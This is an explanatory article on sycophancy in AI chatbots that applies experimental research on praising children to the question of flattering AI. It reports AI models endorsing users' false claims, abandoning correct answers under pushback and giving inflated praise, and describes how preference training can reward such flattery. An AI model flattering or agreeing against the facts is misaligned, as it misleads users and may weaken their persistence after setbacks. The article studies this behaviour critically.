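# What research on praising children shows about the harms of flattering AI

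## What counts as praise, flattery and sycophancy

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. It appears in large language models, which write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot may endorse a false claim, drop a correct answer because the user objected, or call an ordinary essay brilliant. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Psychologists have studied praise for much longer, mostly in children, and some of their experiments suggest that certain kinds of praise do harm. People disagree about whether those results apply to flattery from AI, partly because they use "praise", "flattery" and "sycophancy" loosely.

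### The parts of a flattering reply

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to open a café that sells second-hand books, adds that such cafés hardly ever fail, and asks for an opinion. The plan is reasonable but not original. The chatbot replies that the user is a natural entrepreneur who has clearly thought hard about this, and that the concept is incredibly original. It also agrees that such cafés rarely fail and says it makes sense to feel excited.

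"A natural entrepreneur" is person praise, which credits a trait. "Clearly thought hard" is process praise, which credits effort, strategy or persistence. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) distinguish the two by control, since people can mostly change their effort and strategy, whereas traits such as intelligence are more stable and often beyond their control. Calling the concept original is outcome praise, which some studies call product praise and which evaluates the product or result.

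The word "incredibly" makes that outcome praise inflated. Inflation is a matter of strength, so praise of any target can be inflated. "An incredibly gifted entrepreneur", for example, would be inflated person praise. Inflation is also separate from whether the person deserves the praise. Calling a bookshop café "original" would be too much even without "incredibly", while a superb proof might deserve to be called "incredible".

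The remark about failure rates is agreement, and it is sycophantic if the evidence shows that such cafés often fail. The last part of the reply, about feeling excited, is validation because it accepts a feeling without evaluating the user or the plan. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Sycophantic Praise*, where "I understand why you feel that way" counts as validation and "That is a brilliant insight" as praise. A chatbot can also praise without agreeing. For example, it could correct the user's claim about failure rates and still call the user a born entrepreneur.

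Vennemeyer and colleagues count praise, however warm, as sycophantic only when it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. By this standard, enthusiasm over 5 + 5 may suit a child but looks absurd when the user is a mathematics professor. They found excessive praise in 12% to 32% of replies from each of four models. In one case they collected from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a user in the role of a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and the model credited it with a poetic, contemplative quality. Most cases are less clear. When two schoolteachers, each with more than thirty years' experience, independently labelled replies as excessive or not, they agreed only moderately.

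*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) draws on communication research to define flattery as overt and excessive praise, often strategic, meant to satisfy someone's vanity and win some benefit in return. A flatterer doesn't have to lie, and can simply play up a half-truth or leave out the faults. Du and colleagues argue that an AI system has no intentions and no career to advance, and that its flattery comes from its training data and training objectives. When applied to a chatbot, then, the word "flattery" describes the text and doesn't imply a motive.

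Distinguishing flattery from ordinary friendliness is harder. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves, the reply must move towards that cue, and the move must reduce accuracy or scrutiny or leave out a needed correction. A friendly tone alone does not meet the second condition, but praise without grounds can. The café reply fits the conditions fairly well, since the user showed enthusiasm and the reply falsely claimed the idea was original. A compliment on a routine answer fits less well if the user wasn't seeking one. Vennemeyer and colleagues would still count that compliment as excessive, but it is doubtful that the user gave the cue that the three conditions require.

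### Sycophancy about positions and about the person

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours that researchers had studied as sycophancy. Its taxonomy separates replies about the user's positions (claims and opinions) from replies about the user as a person (traits and emotions), and explicit sycophancy from sycophancy that works through omission, framing and tone. The numbers below show how many papers dealt with each kind; one paper can be counted under several kinds.

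| What the reply concerns | Explicit form | Implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| Position: a claim one can check | Contradicts the correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a mistaken premise (11) |
| Position: an opinion or preference | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Selects or frames evidence in its favour (16) |
| Person: traits | Praises the user's abilities, character, reasoning or work (12) | Defers or lowers standards in a way that implies competence (1) |
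| Person: emotions | Endorses the user's feelings whether or not that is warranted (11) | Puts comfort first, for instance by avoiding feedback that might upset (5) |

A chatbot that gave no compliments and helped the café owner choose shelves without mentioning failure rates would belong in the right-hand column. The counts also show that little of the research concerns praise. Researchers have mostly tested whether models give in on questions with a known answer, which are easier to score.

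Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). "Unwarranted praise directed at the user" ranked fourth, with an average of 1.74, and the second and third items were within 0.03 points of it. Switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user pushes back ranked first, at 2.13. Less explicit ways of deferring to the person scored much lower, with deferential language at 0.21 and leaving out feedback that might hurt at 0.39. For behaviour towards the person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit forms 0.14. For behaviour towards the person's positions, the two averages were almost the same, at 1.13 for explicit forms and 1.20 for implicit ones.

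The experts disagreed a good deal, which those averages don't show. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the experts matched perfectly. The result on praise is also less informative than its rank suggests, because the survey item called the praise "unwarranted", so the experts didn't have to make the difficult judgment of whether it was deserved. The taxonomy puts praise for abilities, character, reasoning and work into one cell, for which the survey had a single explicit item. Researchers evidently regard undeserved praise as sycophancy, but their ratings don't show whether praise for the person is worse than praise for the work, or how harmful either is.

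People who read chatbot conversations also distinguish between kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a rating scale with three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (roughly, fawning) and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot, but obsequiousness was not.

### How training can reward flattery

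In preference training, a developer adjusts a model towards answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Crowd-workers see several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices so that it can score any new answer. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

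This loop doesn't distinguish between answers people liked because they were good and answers they liked because they were pleasant to read. If raters even slightly prefer flattering replies, the reward model can learn that preference, and training against its scores can strengthen it.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, though the data came from the training of models that have long since been replaced. They labelled 15,000 pairs of answers with 23 features and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6%. In a separate test closer to praise, all five assistants gave more positive feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical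 solutions when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it.

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreeable replies is smaller than it first appeared. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies in three sets of human preference data by how far they endorsed the user's claims. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The score measures agreement, so it doesn't show how raters respond to compliments.

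Models may sometimes agree with users for reasons that have little to do with approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took factual questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models sometimes adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, but did so far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. They also followed the user's error about as often when only a private grader would see the answer. If they were agreeing to please the user, this should have changed how often they did so. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, but Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's results do not support so firm a consensus.

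### Terms from psychology, and why the research on children matters

Self-esteem is how positively a person regards themselves overall, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Contingent self-worth is a sense of one's own value that depends on success or approval. A child with high self-esteem can still have contingent self-worth, thinking well of herself all term and then feeling worthless after one bad test. *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) describes how praise might contribute to that reaction, since a child who learns that success meant she was smart may conclude that failure means she is dumb.

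A growth mindset is the belief that ability can be developed, and a fixed mindset is the belief that it cannot. Carol Dweck, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea of mindsets, argued in *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, an ASCD article for educators, that praising students' intelligence gives them "a short burst of pride" and then a long series of bad consequences.

Studies in this field often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Suppose children who heard one kind of praise later solve 6 problems on average, children who heard another kind solve 5, and the standard deviation is 2. Then d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the first group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. With a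 d of 0.2 the figure is 58%, and with no effect it is 50%.

AI researchers such as Vennemeyer and colleagues cite experiments on schoolchildren to explain why excessive praise from a chatbot might matter. In the first study in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998), 128 children aged 10 to 12 worked on pattern puzzles, and all were told that they had done very well, whatever their real score. One group was also told "You must be smart at these problems", another was told "You must have worked hard at these problems", and a third was told nothing more. After a harder set, the experimenter told all the children that they had done a lot worse. The children then rated their enjoyment and their wish to continue, explained why they had done badly, and tried a third set no harder than the first.

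In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) had 64 kindergarten children act out stories with dolls. The children were randomly assigned to have their doll receive person, outcome or process praise for four successes. They then acted out two stories in which the doll made a mistake. Apart from chance differences, the groups differed only in the wording of the praise, so researchers can attribute differences in how the children responded to the mistakes to that wording. Most earlier experiments had studied praise while children were succeeding, when praise for ability sometimes worked better than praise for effort.

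The setback matters for chatbot users too, since the café owner may hear the praise in the evening and the bank's refusal a month later. Chatbot research has mostly lacked a direct equivalent of the studies on children, in which people hear differently worded praise and then fail. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared an assistant that affirmed users' views with a neutral one and gave both the same instructions on tone and style, so it tested the effect of agreement but not of praise.

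There are four competing views of what the research on children implies for AI flattery. The first is that it matters what is praised, because "you are gifted" does more damage than "you worked hard" once the person fails. The second is that inflated praise is the danger, especially for people with low self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues (2013), in *On feeding those hungry for praise*, suspected that adults are most inclined to praise the children whom some forms of praise hurt most. The third view, held by sceptics, is that the findings on praise and mindset are too weak to guide what a chatbot should do. The fourth is that agreement does the harm, by leaving people surer of mistaken beliefs, while praise mostly makes the conversation more enjoyable.

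## The case that praising the person does harm after failure

Many adults think that telling a child she is clever builds her confidence and makes her keener to learn. When Mueller and Dweck polled parents, 85% believed they had to praise their children's ability after a good performance to make them feel smart. Mueller and Dweck think the child also learns from the compliment that a score reveals how smart a person is, because the adult called her smart after seeing one page of puzzles. When she later gets a bad score, she can conclude by the same rule that she isn't smart.

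If a child is told "You must have worked hard" after a success and explains a later failure the same way, she concludes that she did too little or went about it the wrong way, both of which she can change. A child who was told that she is smart also has a reputation to protect, so she may prefer tasks that keep it safe over tasks that would teach her something. Kamins and Dweck extend the argument beyond intelligence. They think that praise for the whole child, such as "I'm very proud of you", can also make her self-worth depend on success.

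Part of the effect may come from grammar. Corpus and Good describe research by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues on generic wording. "You are good at math" implies that the result came from a lasting trait, whereas "You did a good job in math" refers to one occasion and raises fewer expectations about the next.

The argument concerns praise that the child believes. Dweck (1999), in *Caution–Praise Can Be Dangerous*, treats praise for easy work as a different problem, since pupils may suspect that the adult thinks they can't do any better. Dweck's experiments with Mueller and Kamins tested praise for ability after success on a challenging task, where pupils had no reason to think the adult was just being kind. Kamins and Dweck expected harm only after a setback and made no prediction about what happens while children are succeeding, so the argument doesn't imply that such praise feels bad at the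 time.

### Mueller and Dweck's first study

Each of the 128 fifth graders worked alone with an experimenter, who taught them one strategy for the pattern puzzles and gave them four minutes to work on ten. Children solved 5.2 on average, but the experimenter told every child that at least 80% of their answers were right, adding "That's a really high score." She then told 41 of the children that they must be smart and another 41 that they must have worked hard. The remaining 46 heard nothing more.

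Before any failure, the children chose what kind of problems they would like to do if there was time at the end. Three of the four options would help them keep a good record, such as "problems that are pretty easy, so I'll do well". The fourth was "problems that I'll learn a lot from, even if I won't look so smart". Every child then experienced the same failure, whichever option they had chosen.

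The children failed at a set of ten problems suited to seventh graders, solving only 1.6 on average. The experimenter told them they had got no more than half of their answers right. To measure persistence, she asked how much they would like to take the problems home. Before starting the third set, the children adjusted a disk of overlapping coloured circles, divided into 36 segments, to show how much they blamed their failure on a lack of effort, ability or time.

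| Measure | "You must be smart" | High score only | "You must have worked hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose problems for looking good over problems for learning | 67% | about half | 8% |
| Wish to take the problems home (1 to 6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Blame given to low ability (segments) | 16.5 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Blame given to low effort (segments) | 4.9 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
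| Change in score from first set to third | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

The differences between the two kinds of praise are large. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the effect size (d) is about 1.0 for the wish to continue, 0.9 for enjoyment and 1.3 for the change in score. The drop in score is surprising because the children had already practised on twenty puzzles, which should have helped them. Children who had actually done well on the first set responded to the praise in the same way as those who had done badly.

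All three groups rated their overall performance similarly. The children praised as smart didn't see their failure as any worse than the other groups saw theirs, so Mueller and Dweck conclude that the same failure meant something different to those children.

The control group, in the middle column, also heard that they did very well and had a really high score, so the study compares "you must be smart" with a plain compliment on the result rather than with no praise. Children praised as smart did reliably worse than the control group on enjoyment, the wish to continue and later score, but the difference in how much they blamed their ability could have been chance. Comparing the two outer columns overstates the harm, because effort praise had benefits of its own. The outer columns differ by 2.13 points in later score, and about half of that gap is between the "smart" group and the control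 group.

### What the other five studies added

Children praised as smart did not enjoy the puzzles less before they failed, which suggests that failure played a part in the later difference. In two studies of 51 children each, Mueller and Dweck asked children straight after their success how much they enjoyed the puzzles, how much they wanted to continue and how well they expected to do next. The groups did not differ on any of these. In one of the studies, average enjoyment was 4.97 out of 6 after intelligence praise and 5.00 after effort praise.

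Some differences did appear before any failure. In the first study, 69% of the children praised as smart chose problems that would make them look good, compared with 12% of those praised for effort. The second study found no reliable difference here. It also offered children a choice between a folder of "interesting new strategies" and a folder with other children's average scores. Of those praised as smart, 76% took the scores, compared with 24% of those praised for effort. The children who took the scores passed up advice on solving the puzzles, even though they had reason to expect more of them.

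Another study, of 88 children, repeated the original procedure and then asked the children to describe the third set of problems for a child in another state, including how many they had solved. The experimenters took care to convince the children that no adult would see their answers. Of the children praised as smart, 38% (eleven children) gave a false score, against 13% (four) of those praised for effort and 14% (four) of the control group. Every false score was too high, so poor memory is an unlikely explanation. The groups were small, with about 30 children in each, and the exaggerations were modest, raising a group's average by less than half a problem.

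Mueller and Dweck tested whether the children were only afraid of disappointing the adult who had called them smart. One experimenter gave the praise, and a second, who knew nothing about it, told the children they had done badly. Children praised as smart still enjoyed the problems less than those praised for effort, at 3.92 against 5.19. In the last study, the children failed on a different kind of puzzle, in case they had taken the first kind for an intelligence test. The difference in enjoyment remained, but the two groups no longer differed reliably in their wish to continue. The children praised as smart also agreed more strongly that intelligence is fixed, rating the statement 4.13 out of 6, against 2.56 for those praised for effort.

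Four of the six studies included a failure, and in all four the children praised as smart enjoyed the problems less than the control group did. The evidence on performance is less consistent. The children praised as smart later scored reliably below the control group only in the first study, and in the last one the clearest result was that children praised for effort scored higher than both other groups. The two studies that dealt with alternative explanations had only 15 or 16 children per group. All six studies involved an unfamiliar task and a single session with a stranger. Li and Bates later tried to replicate the main results and found much weaker support for them.

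### Younger children, and a group that heard no praise

In role-plays with kindergarten children, Kamins and Dweck used three versions of person praise: "I'm very proud of you", "You're a good girl" (or boy) and "You're really good at this". The two versions of process praise commented on trying hard or finding a good way to do the task, and the one version of outcome praise was "That's the right way to do it". After three successes, the groups rated the doll's work almost identically, each at about 4.8 or higher out of 5.

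The groups differed once the stories involved mistakes. In one, the doll built a Lego house for the teacher and forgot the windows. Children who had heard person praise rated the house at 1.97, compared with 3.25 after outcome praise and 3.48 after process praise. They were also less likely to say that the story made them feel smart, good or nice. When asked to finish the story, some of them said things like "I'd be punished", while children who had heard process praise more often talked about putting in the windows. Children who had heard outcome praise rated the work and themselves much as the process group did, but they were about as likely as the person group to believe that a child who makes mistakes is bad or that bad behaviour lasts.

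Every child in that experiment heard some kind of praise, so person praise may have done harm or may only have helped less than the alternatives. *The Effects of Person Versus Performance Praise on Children's Motivation* (Henderlong Corpus and Lepper, 2007) tried to find out which by adding a group that heard only "OK" where the others heard praise. The 93 fourth and fifth graders built shapes from the seven pieces of a tangram puzzle. Every child received a score of 90% on the first set and 60% on a much harder second set, which the experimenter called "not a very good score". The children then ranked six possible gifts, including a tangram set.

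Praise made no difference to how boys ranked the tangrams. Among girls, average preference (a higher number means a stronger preference) was 5.17 after product praise, 5.08 after process praise, 4.63 after no praise and 3.58 after person praise. Henderlong Corpus and Lepper interpret this as person praise dampening the girls' motivation. But they report reliable differences only between person praise and the other two kinds of praise, not between person praise and no praise, and each group had only about eleven girls. When the children ranked the gifts again several weeks later, girls averaged 3.5 after person praise and 3.71 after no praise, while the other two groups were still near 5. By then the result looked more like a lasting benefit of product and process praise than lasting harm from person praise.

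The type of praise also had no reliable effect on what the children said about their motivation, how long they played with tangrams when free to choose, or how they explained their failure. The last result matters because the theory depends on person praise making children attribute failure to low ability, and the study found no reliable evidence that it did.

A second experiment, with 76 children aged four and five, went against the general warning about person praise. When the puzzles were put in their classroom one to three weeks later, children who had heard any kind of praise were more likely to play with them than children who had heard none. Person praise helped, though seemingly less than the other kinds. Henderlong Corpus and Lepper suggest that children this young may not yet be able to apply what they learn about success to failure.

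### Shame after losing a game

The experiment in *On feeding those hungry for praise* had more children and a proper control group that received no praise. Brummelman and colleagues told 313 Dutch children, aged 8 to 13, that they would play an online reaction game against a child from another school while the game's webmaster watched over the internet. In fact, a computer ran everything. After a practice round, a message appeared beside a video of the webmaster typing. One group read "Wow, you're great!", another read "Wow, you did a great job!", and the third got no comment on how they had played. The computer then told each child, at random, that they had won or lost.

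The children rated how ashamed, stupid, ridiculous, humiliated and foolish they felt, from 0 to 4, before and after the game. Among those who lost, shame rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after person praise and hardly changed in the other two groups. Adjusting for their earlier ratings, losers who had heard "you're great" felt more shame than losers who had heard no praise (d = 0.55). Among winners, shame fell in all three groups.

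The effect was strongest in children with low self-esteem. Lower self-esteem went with more shame only when a child had heard person praise and then lost. (An experiment on children's drawings found that children with low self-esteem were similarly vulnerable to inflated praise.) The shame finding is the best evidence that person praise can leave a child worse off than no praise. But it covers only one emotion, measured minutes after a game, and even the most affected group's average was near the bottom of the scale. The process praise in this experiment, "you did a great job", is also closer to what other studies call outcome praise. The results are therefore better evidence against praising the person than for praising effort in particular.

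In a separate study, Brummelman and colleagues asked 357 parents to write down what they would say to six imaginary children who had done something well. Person praise made up 30% of the responses to children described as having low self-esteem and 14% of those to children with high self-esteem. If parents do this in real life, the children most likely to feel shame after a failure hear the most person praise.

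### Praise at home

In all of these experiments, the praise was a few sentences from a stranger. For *Parent Praise to 1- to 3-Year-Olds Predicts Children's Motivational Frameworks* (2013), Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues instead observed parents talking to their children at home at ages one, two and three. Children whose parents had given a higher share of process praise were more likely, in second or third grade, to believe that intelligence can develop and to want challenges. Gunderson, Sorhagen and colleagues followed 53 of these children into fourth grade and found that early process praise also predicted their academic achievement.

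Early person praise, however, was not associated with a later belief that ability is fixed. The home observations therefore support the claim that process praise helps, but not that person praise harms. With so few families, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. The children were also younger than the preschoolers whom person praise had helped in Henderlong Corpus and Lepper's experiment, so harm may begin only at a later age. Corpus and Good cite a study by Pomerantz and Kempner that fits this explanation. It found that when mothers used more person praise for daily schoolwork, their children were more likely to avoid challenges and see ability as fixed six months later.

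None of this shows that the praise caused the beliefs. Parents who praise effort may also help more with homework, set harder tasks or talk differently about their own mistakes, and any of these could affect a child. Children can also influence how their parents praise them. Parents in Brummelman and colleagues' study gave more person praise to children who seemed unsure of themselves, and such children might avoid challenges whatever their parents said.

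Surveys that return to the same families help a little with this. In *Parents' responses to children's math performance in early elementary school*, Barger, Wu and colleagues asked 546 American parents twice over a year how they responded to their children's performance in math. They also assessed how the children, aged about seven and a half, were getting on with the subject. Surveying families twice lets researchers check whether a parent's responses came before a change in the child. They still can't rule out something else that shaped both, such as a teacher's report that the child was struggling. Parents may also misremember what they say to their children, or make it sound better than it was. Only random assignment removes these problems, and the experiments that used it covered only minutes to a few weeks.

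### College students

Most chatbot users are not children, but few studies have tested praise on adults. *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation* (Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus, 2011) tested 111 undergraduates at a small American college. The students searched drawings for a hidden name while listening to music, and they thought the study was about the music. After two apparent successes, they received written feedback. Some read "You're really good at these!" and "You must have a natural talent!", some read praise for effort and strategy, and some read only their scores. All of them then read that they had done worse than average on a third drawing.

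Before the failure, the kind of praise made no difference to how much the students enjoyed the task. Afterwards, their average interest and enjoyment on a seven-point scale was 5.65 with process praise, 5.28 with no praise and 5.03 with person praise. Only the difference between the two kinds of praise was reliable, so the experiment did not show that person praise was worse than no praise for the students as a whole.

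The results varied by year of study. Second- and third-year students reported less interest after person praise (4.50) than after no praise (5.56). Final-year students gained from process praise, and person praise did them no evident harm, while first-year students barely responded to either. Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus had no firm prediction about how year of study would matter, and they combined the second and third years after seeing that they reacted alike, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. As in the tangram experiment, praise had no detectable effect on how people explained their performance. The measures of explanation may have been poor, or person praise may work differently from how the theory proposes.

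Person praise may also do harm through self-worth. An experiment in *From vulnerability to resilience* (2004) manipulated beliefs about intelligence without using praise. Among participants whose self-worth depended on academic success, those primed to think intelligence is fixed had lower self-esteem after failing a test than after passing it, while those primed to think it can grow did not. If person praise encourages people both to tie their self-worth to success and to see ability as fixed, as Mueller and Dweck suspect, it would combine the two conditions under which failure hurt self-esteem most.

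### What this predicts about chatbots

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that she is a brilliant writer and tells another that the second chapter of her novel is tense and well paced. Two months later, publishers reject both users' novels. On this view, the first user should be more likely to decide that she has no talent and less likely to revise her book. She may also be more ashamed of the rejection and more inclined to hide it. During the conversation with the chatbot, though, she should feel at least as good as the second user.

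Early results on praise show that this first stage can be misleading. In a 1987 experiment by Koestner and colleagues, which Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus discuss, college students praised for ability performed better and spent longer on later puzzles than those praised for effort, but the experiment had no failure phase. A chatbot study that asks users how they feel at the end of the conversation also has no failure phase, so it could find person praise harmless or even helpful if the harm appears only after a later setback. To test the prediction, researchers would have to randomly assign people to person praise, praise for the work or no praise, give them all the same setback, and then measure whether they carry on.

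A shorter study might still pick up an early sign. In most of Mueller and Dweck's studies that measured children's preferences before they had failed at anything, those praised as smart preferred problems that would make them look good. Researchers could test for this preference in chatbot users by letting them choose between a demanding exercise and a safe one, or between advice on improving their draft and a ranking of it against other people's.

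A chatbot's praise could do harm even if the bad news came from elsewhere. Intelligence praise from one experimenter still affected children when another reported the failure, and when the failure came on a new kind of puzzle. So a compliment on someone's mind during a coding session could affect how they take a poor exam result. A few such compliments might be enough. Corpus and Good report an experiment by Zentall and Morris in which kindergartners persisted less even when only a quarter of the praise they heard was for the person.

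On this account, accurate praise isn't much safer than inflated praise. The children who had really done well on Mueller and Dweck's first set of puzzles were as vulnerable as the rest. AI researchers usually count praise as sycophantic when it exceeds what the user deserves, but "you are brilliant" could do this kind of damage even to a brilliant user.

How the chatbot responds after the setback may also matter, because many users will take the rejection letter back to it. Mueller and Dweck suggested, but did not test, that explaining a failure by effort might undo some of the harm from earlier praise for intelligence. Pointing out a slow opening gives users something to fix, while telling them they are still brilliant encourages them to treat the next rejection as another measure of their talent.

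## The case that inflated praise harms people with low self-esteem

The argument against person praise doesn't apply to calling a chapter "incredibly well paced", because that praises the work. On another view, though, the word "incredibly" can itself do harm, because praise sets a standard. A child who hears that she made an incredibly beautiful drawing may conclude that people now expect drawings that good from her. A confident child may welcome the chance to make another, but one who doubts herself may enjoy the compliment and then pick something easy, so that nobody finds out she can't do it again.

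Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues tested this argument in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014). Earlier research suggested that people with high self-esteem look for chances to show what they can do, while people with low self-esteem avoid situations that might expose a weakness. They therefore predicted that inflated praise would lead children with high self-esteem to seek challenges and children with low self-esteem to avoid them. Person praise does its harm after a child fails, but inflated praise could do harm sooner, because fear of failing could affect which task the child chooses next.

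### Who hears the most inflated praise

In the first of their three studies, 712 adults, mostly mothers, read about six imaginary children who had made a drawing, solved a maths problem or played the piano. Three of the children had high self-esteem ("Lisa usually likes the kind of person she is") and three had low self-esteem ("Sarah is often unhappy with herself"). The adults wrote what they would say to each child. Two coders, who didn't know which child a comment was for, counted praise as inflated if it contained a word that signalled a very positive evaluation. This definition is broad, since it includes "Very well done!" and excludes only plainer praise such as "Well done!"

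By that definition, 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem was inflated, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem (d = 0.46). Parents and teachers showed this difference to a similar extent. Brummelman and colleagues think adults see low self-esteem as a problem that praise can fix. In an earlier survey, 87% of adults agreed that children need praise to feel good about themselves.

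For the second study, the researchers filmed 114 parents at home as they gave their children, aged 7 to 11, twelve arithmetic exercises. The children had completed a self-esteem questionnaire several days before. Parents praised their children about six times in five minutes, and a quarter of that praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how many answers the child got right and how much plain praise the parent gave.

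A correlation of that size means that self-esteem accounts for about 5% of the variation in inflated praise, so the tendency is weak. The study also can't show whether parents inflate their praise because a child seems unsure or whether the praise made the child unsure. Much of this praise was probably deserved, because the coders judged only its wording and the children got 11 of the 12 answers right on average.

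### The drawing experiment

The third study tested the effects of inflated praise on 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a science museum in Amsterdam. The children filled in a self-esteem questionnaire and then copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*, believing that a professional painter in another room would look at their drawings. The painter did not exist, and the researchers randomly chose which of three notes each child received. One read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", another read "You made a beautiful drawing!", and the third did not comment on the drawing's quality.

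The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with a difficult version and an easy one. The experimenter told them they might make many mistakes on the difficult pictures but would learn a lot, and that they would make few mistakes on the easy ones and learn little. The study measured challenge seeking by the number of difficult pictures each child chose, from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.07.

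The effect of the praise depended on the child's self-esteem, a pattern statisticians call an interaction (F(2, 234) = 4.49, p = 0.012, partial η² = 0.04). Neither praise nor self-esteem made a reliable difference on its own. If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least this strong about once in 80 tries. The interaction accounted for about 4% of the variation in choices that the other factors did not explain.

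Self-esteem scores ran from 0 to 3, with an average of 2.40 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Among children given inflated praise, those one standard deviation lower in self-esteem chose about 0.26 fewer difficult pictures. Among children given plain praise, those one standard deviation lower chose about 0.29 more. Self-esteem was not reliably related to the choices of children given no praise.

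Compared with plain praise, inflated praise reliably reduced challenge seeking only among children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average. It increased challenge seeking among those more than 0.5 standard deviations above average. If self-esteem followed a bell curve, about 10% of children would fall in the first group and 31% in the second. The lower cut-off is a score of about 1.9, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so "low" means low compared with other young museum visitors.

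These cut-offs come from comparing inflated praise with plain praise rather than with no praise. Part of the gap among less confident children may therefore be due to plain praise encouraging them, so the experiment is weaker evidence that inflated praise leaves them worse off than no praise.

### Why one word might matter

Brummelman and colleagues checked two other explanations and found support for neither. Children with low self-esteem didn't seem to think the painter was insincere, since children found all three notes equally sincere, whatever their self-esteem. They also didn't seem to take such lavish praise as a sign that he thought they couldn't do any better, since neither kind of praise made children think he doubted their ability.

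The second explanation may still apply elsewhere. In *You did incredibly well!*, a study of teachers' praise, children compared a pupil who had received inflated praise with one who had received modest praise. Most thought the pupil given inflated praise was less smart (79%) and had worked harder (83%). But they were judging someone else, and a child may be less suspicious of praise she receives herself.

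That leaves fear of missing a high standard as the preferred explanation, but nobody measured that fear. The researchers did not ask the children what they thought the painter would expect next time, or whether they were afraid of disappointing him. The shame that children with low self-esteem felt after receiving person praise and losing a game is broadly consistent with this explanation, although that praise was about the child rather than a drawing.

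### How much depends on a few children

Few children in the museum had very low self-esteem, so a handful of them could have strongly influenced the result. In *A Practical Illustration of Methods to Deal with Potential Outliers*, Verkoeijen, Polak and Bouwmeester (2018) repeated the analysis on the original data, using several standard rules to identify unusual or influential cases. The table shows the result after removing each set of children that those rules identified.

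| Children removed | Size of the interaction (η²) | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 3 with extremely low self-esteem | 0.021 | 0.090 |
| 6 with self-esteem below 1.5 | 0.009 | 0.371 |
| 7 with a large influence on the overall analysis | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| 17 with a large influence on the interaction itself | 0.020 | 0.114 |

Verkoeijen and colleagues report that the interaction stopped being statistically significant in six of their twelve reanalyses. The result is weaker than that count suggests, because five of the six reanalyses in which it stayed significant used rules so lenient that they removed no children, and so repeated the original analysis. Every rule that removed any children made the result non-significant.

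The other analysis in which the interaction remained (p = 0.014) was a robust regression by Brummelman's team, which keeps every child but gives less weight to those far from the general pattern. There is also a good reason to keep the children with the lowest scores. The theory is about them, so removing them could hide a real effect. Verkoeijen and colleagues accept that the effect may be real but confined to children with very low self-esteem. Even so, six children spread over three conditions are weak evidence for a claim about insecure people in general. Other researchers have also found that the Dutch version of the questionnaire is unreliable for boys of this age.

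No independent team appears to have published a replication of the drawing experiment. The closest study is a later experiment by the same lead author.

### A second experiment, in virtual reality

For *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) tested 202 children aged 8 to 12 at the same museum. Each child wore a headset and tried sixty times to copy a straight line in the air, without seeing what they had drawn. After each attempt, the program showed only whether they had succeeded. It judged them against their own recent attempts, so that all the children failed often enough to be studied. Halfway through, a parent told the child through headphones "You did well!", "You did incredibly well!" or nothing about the performance.

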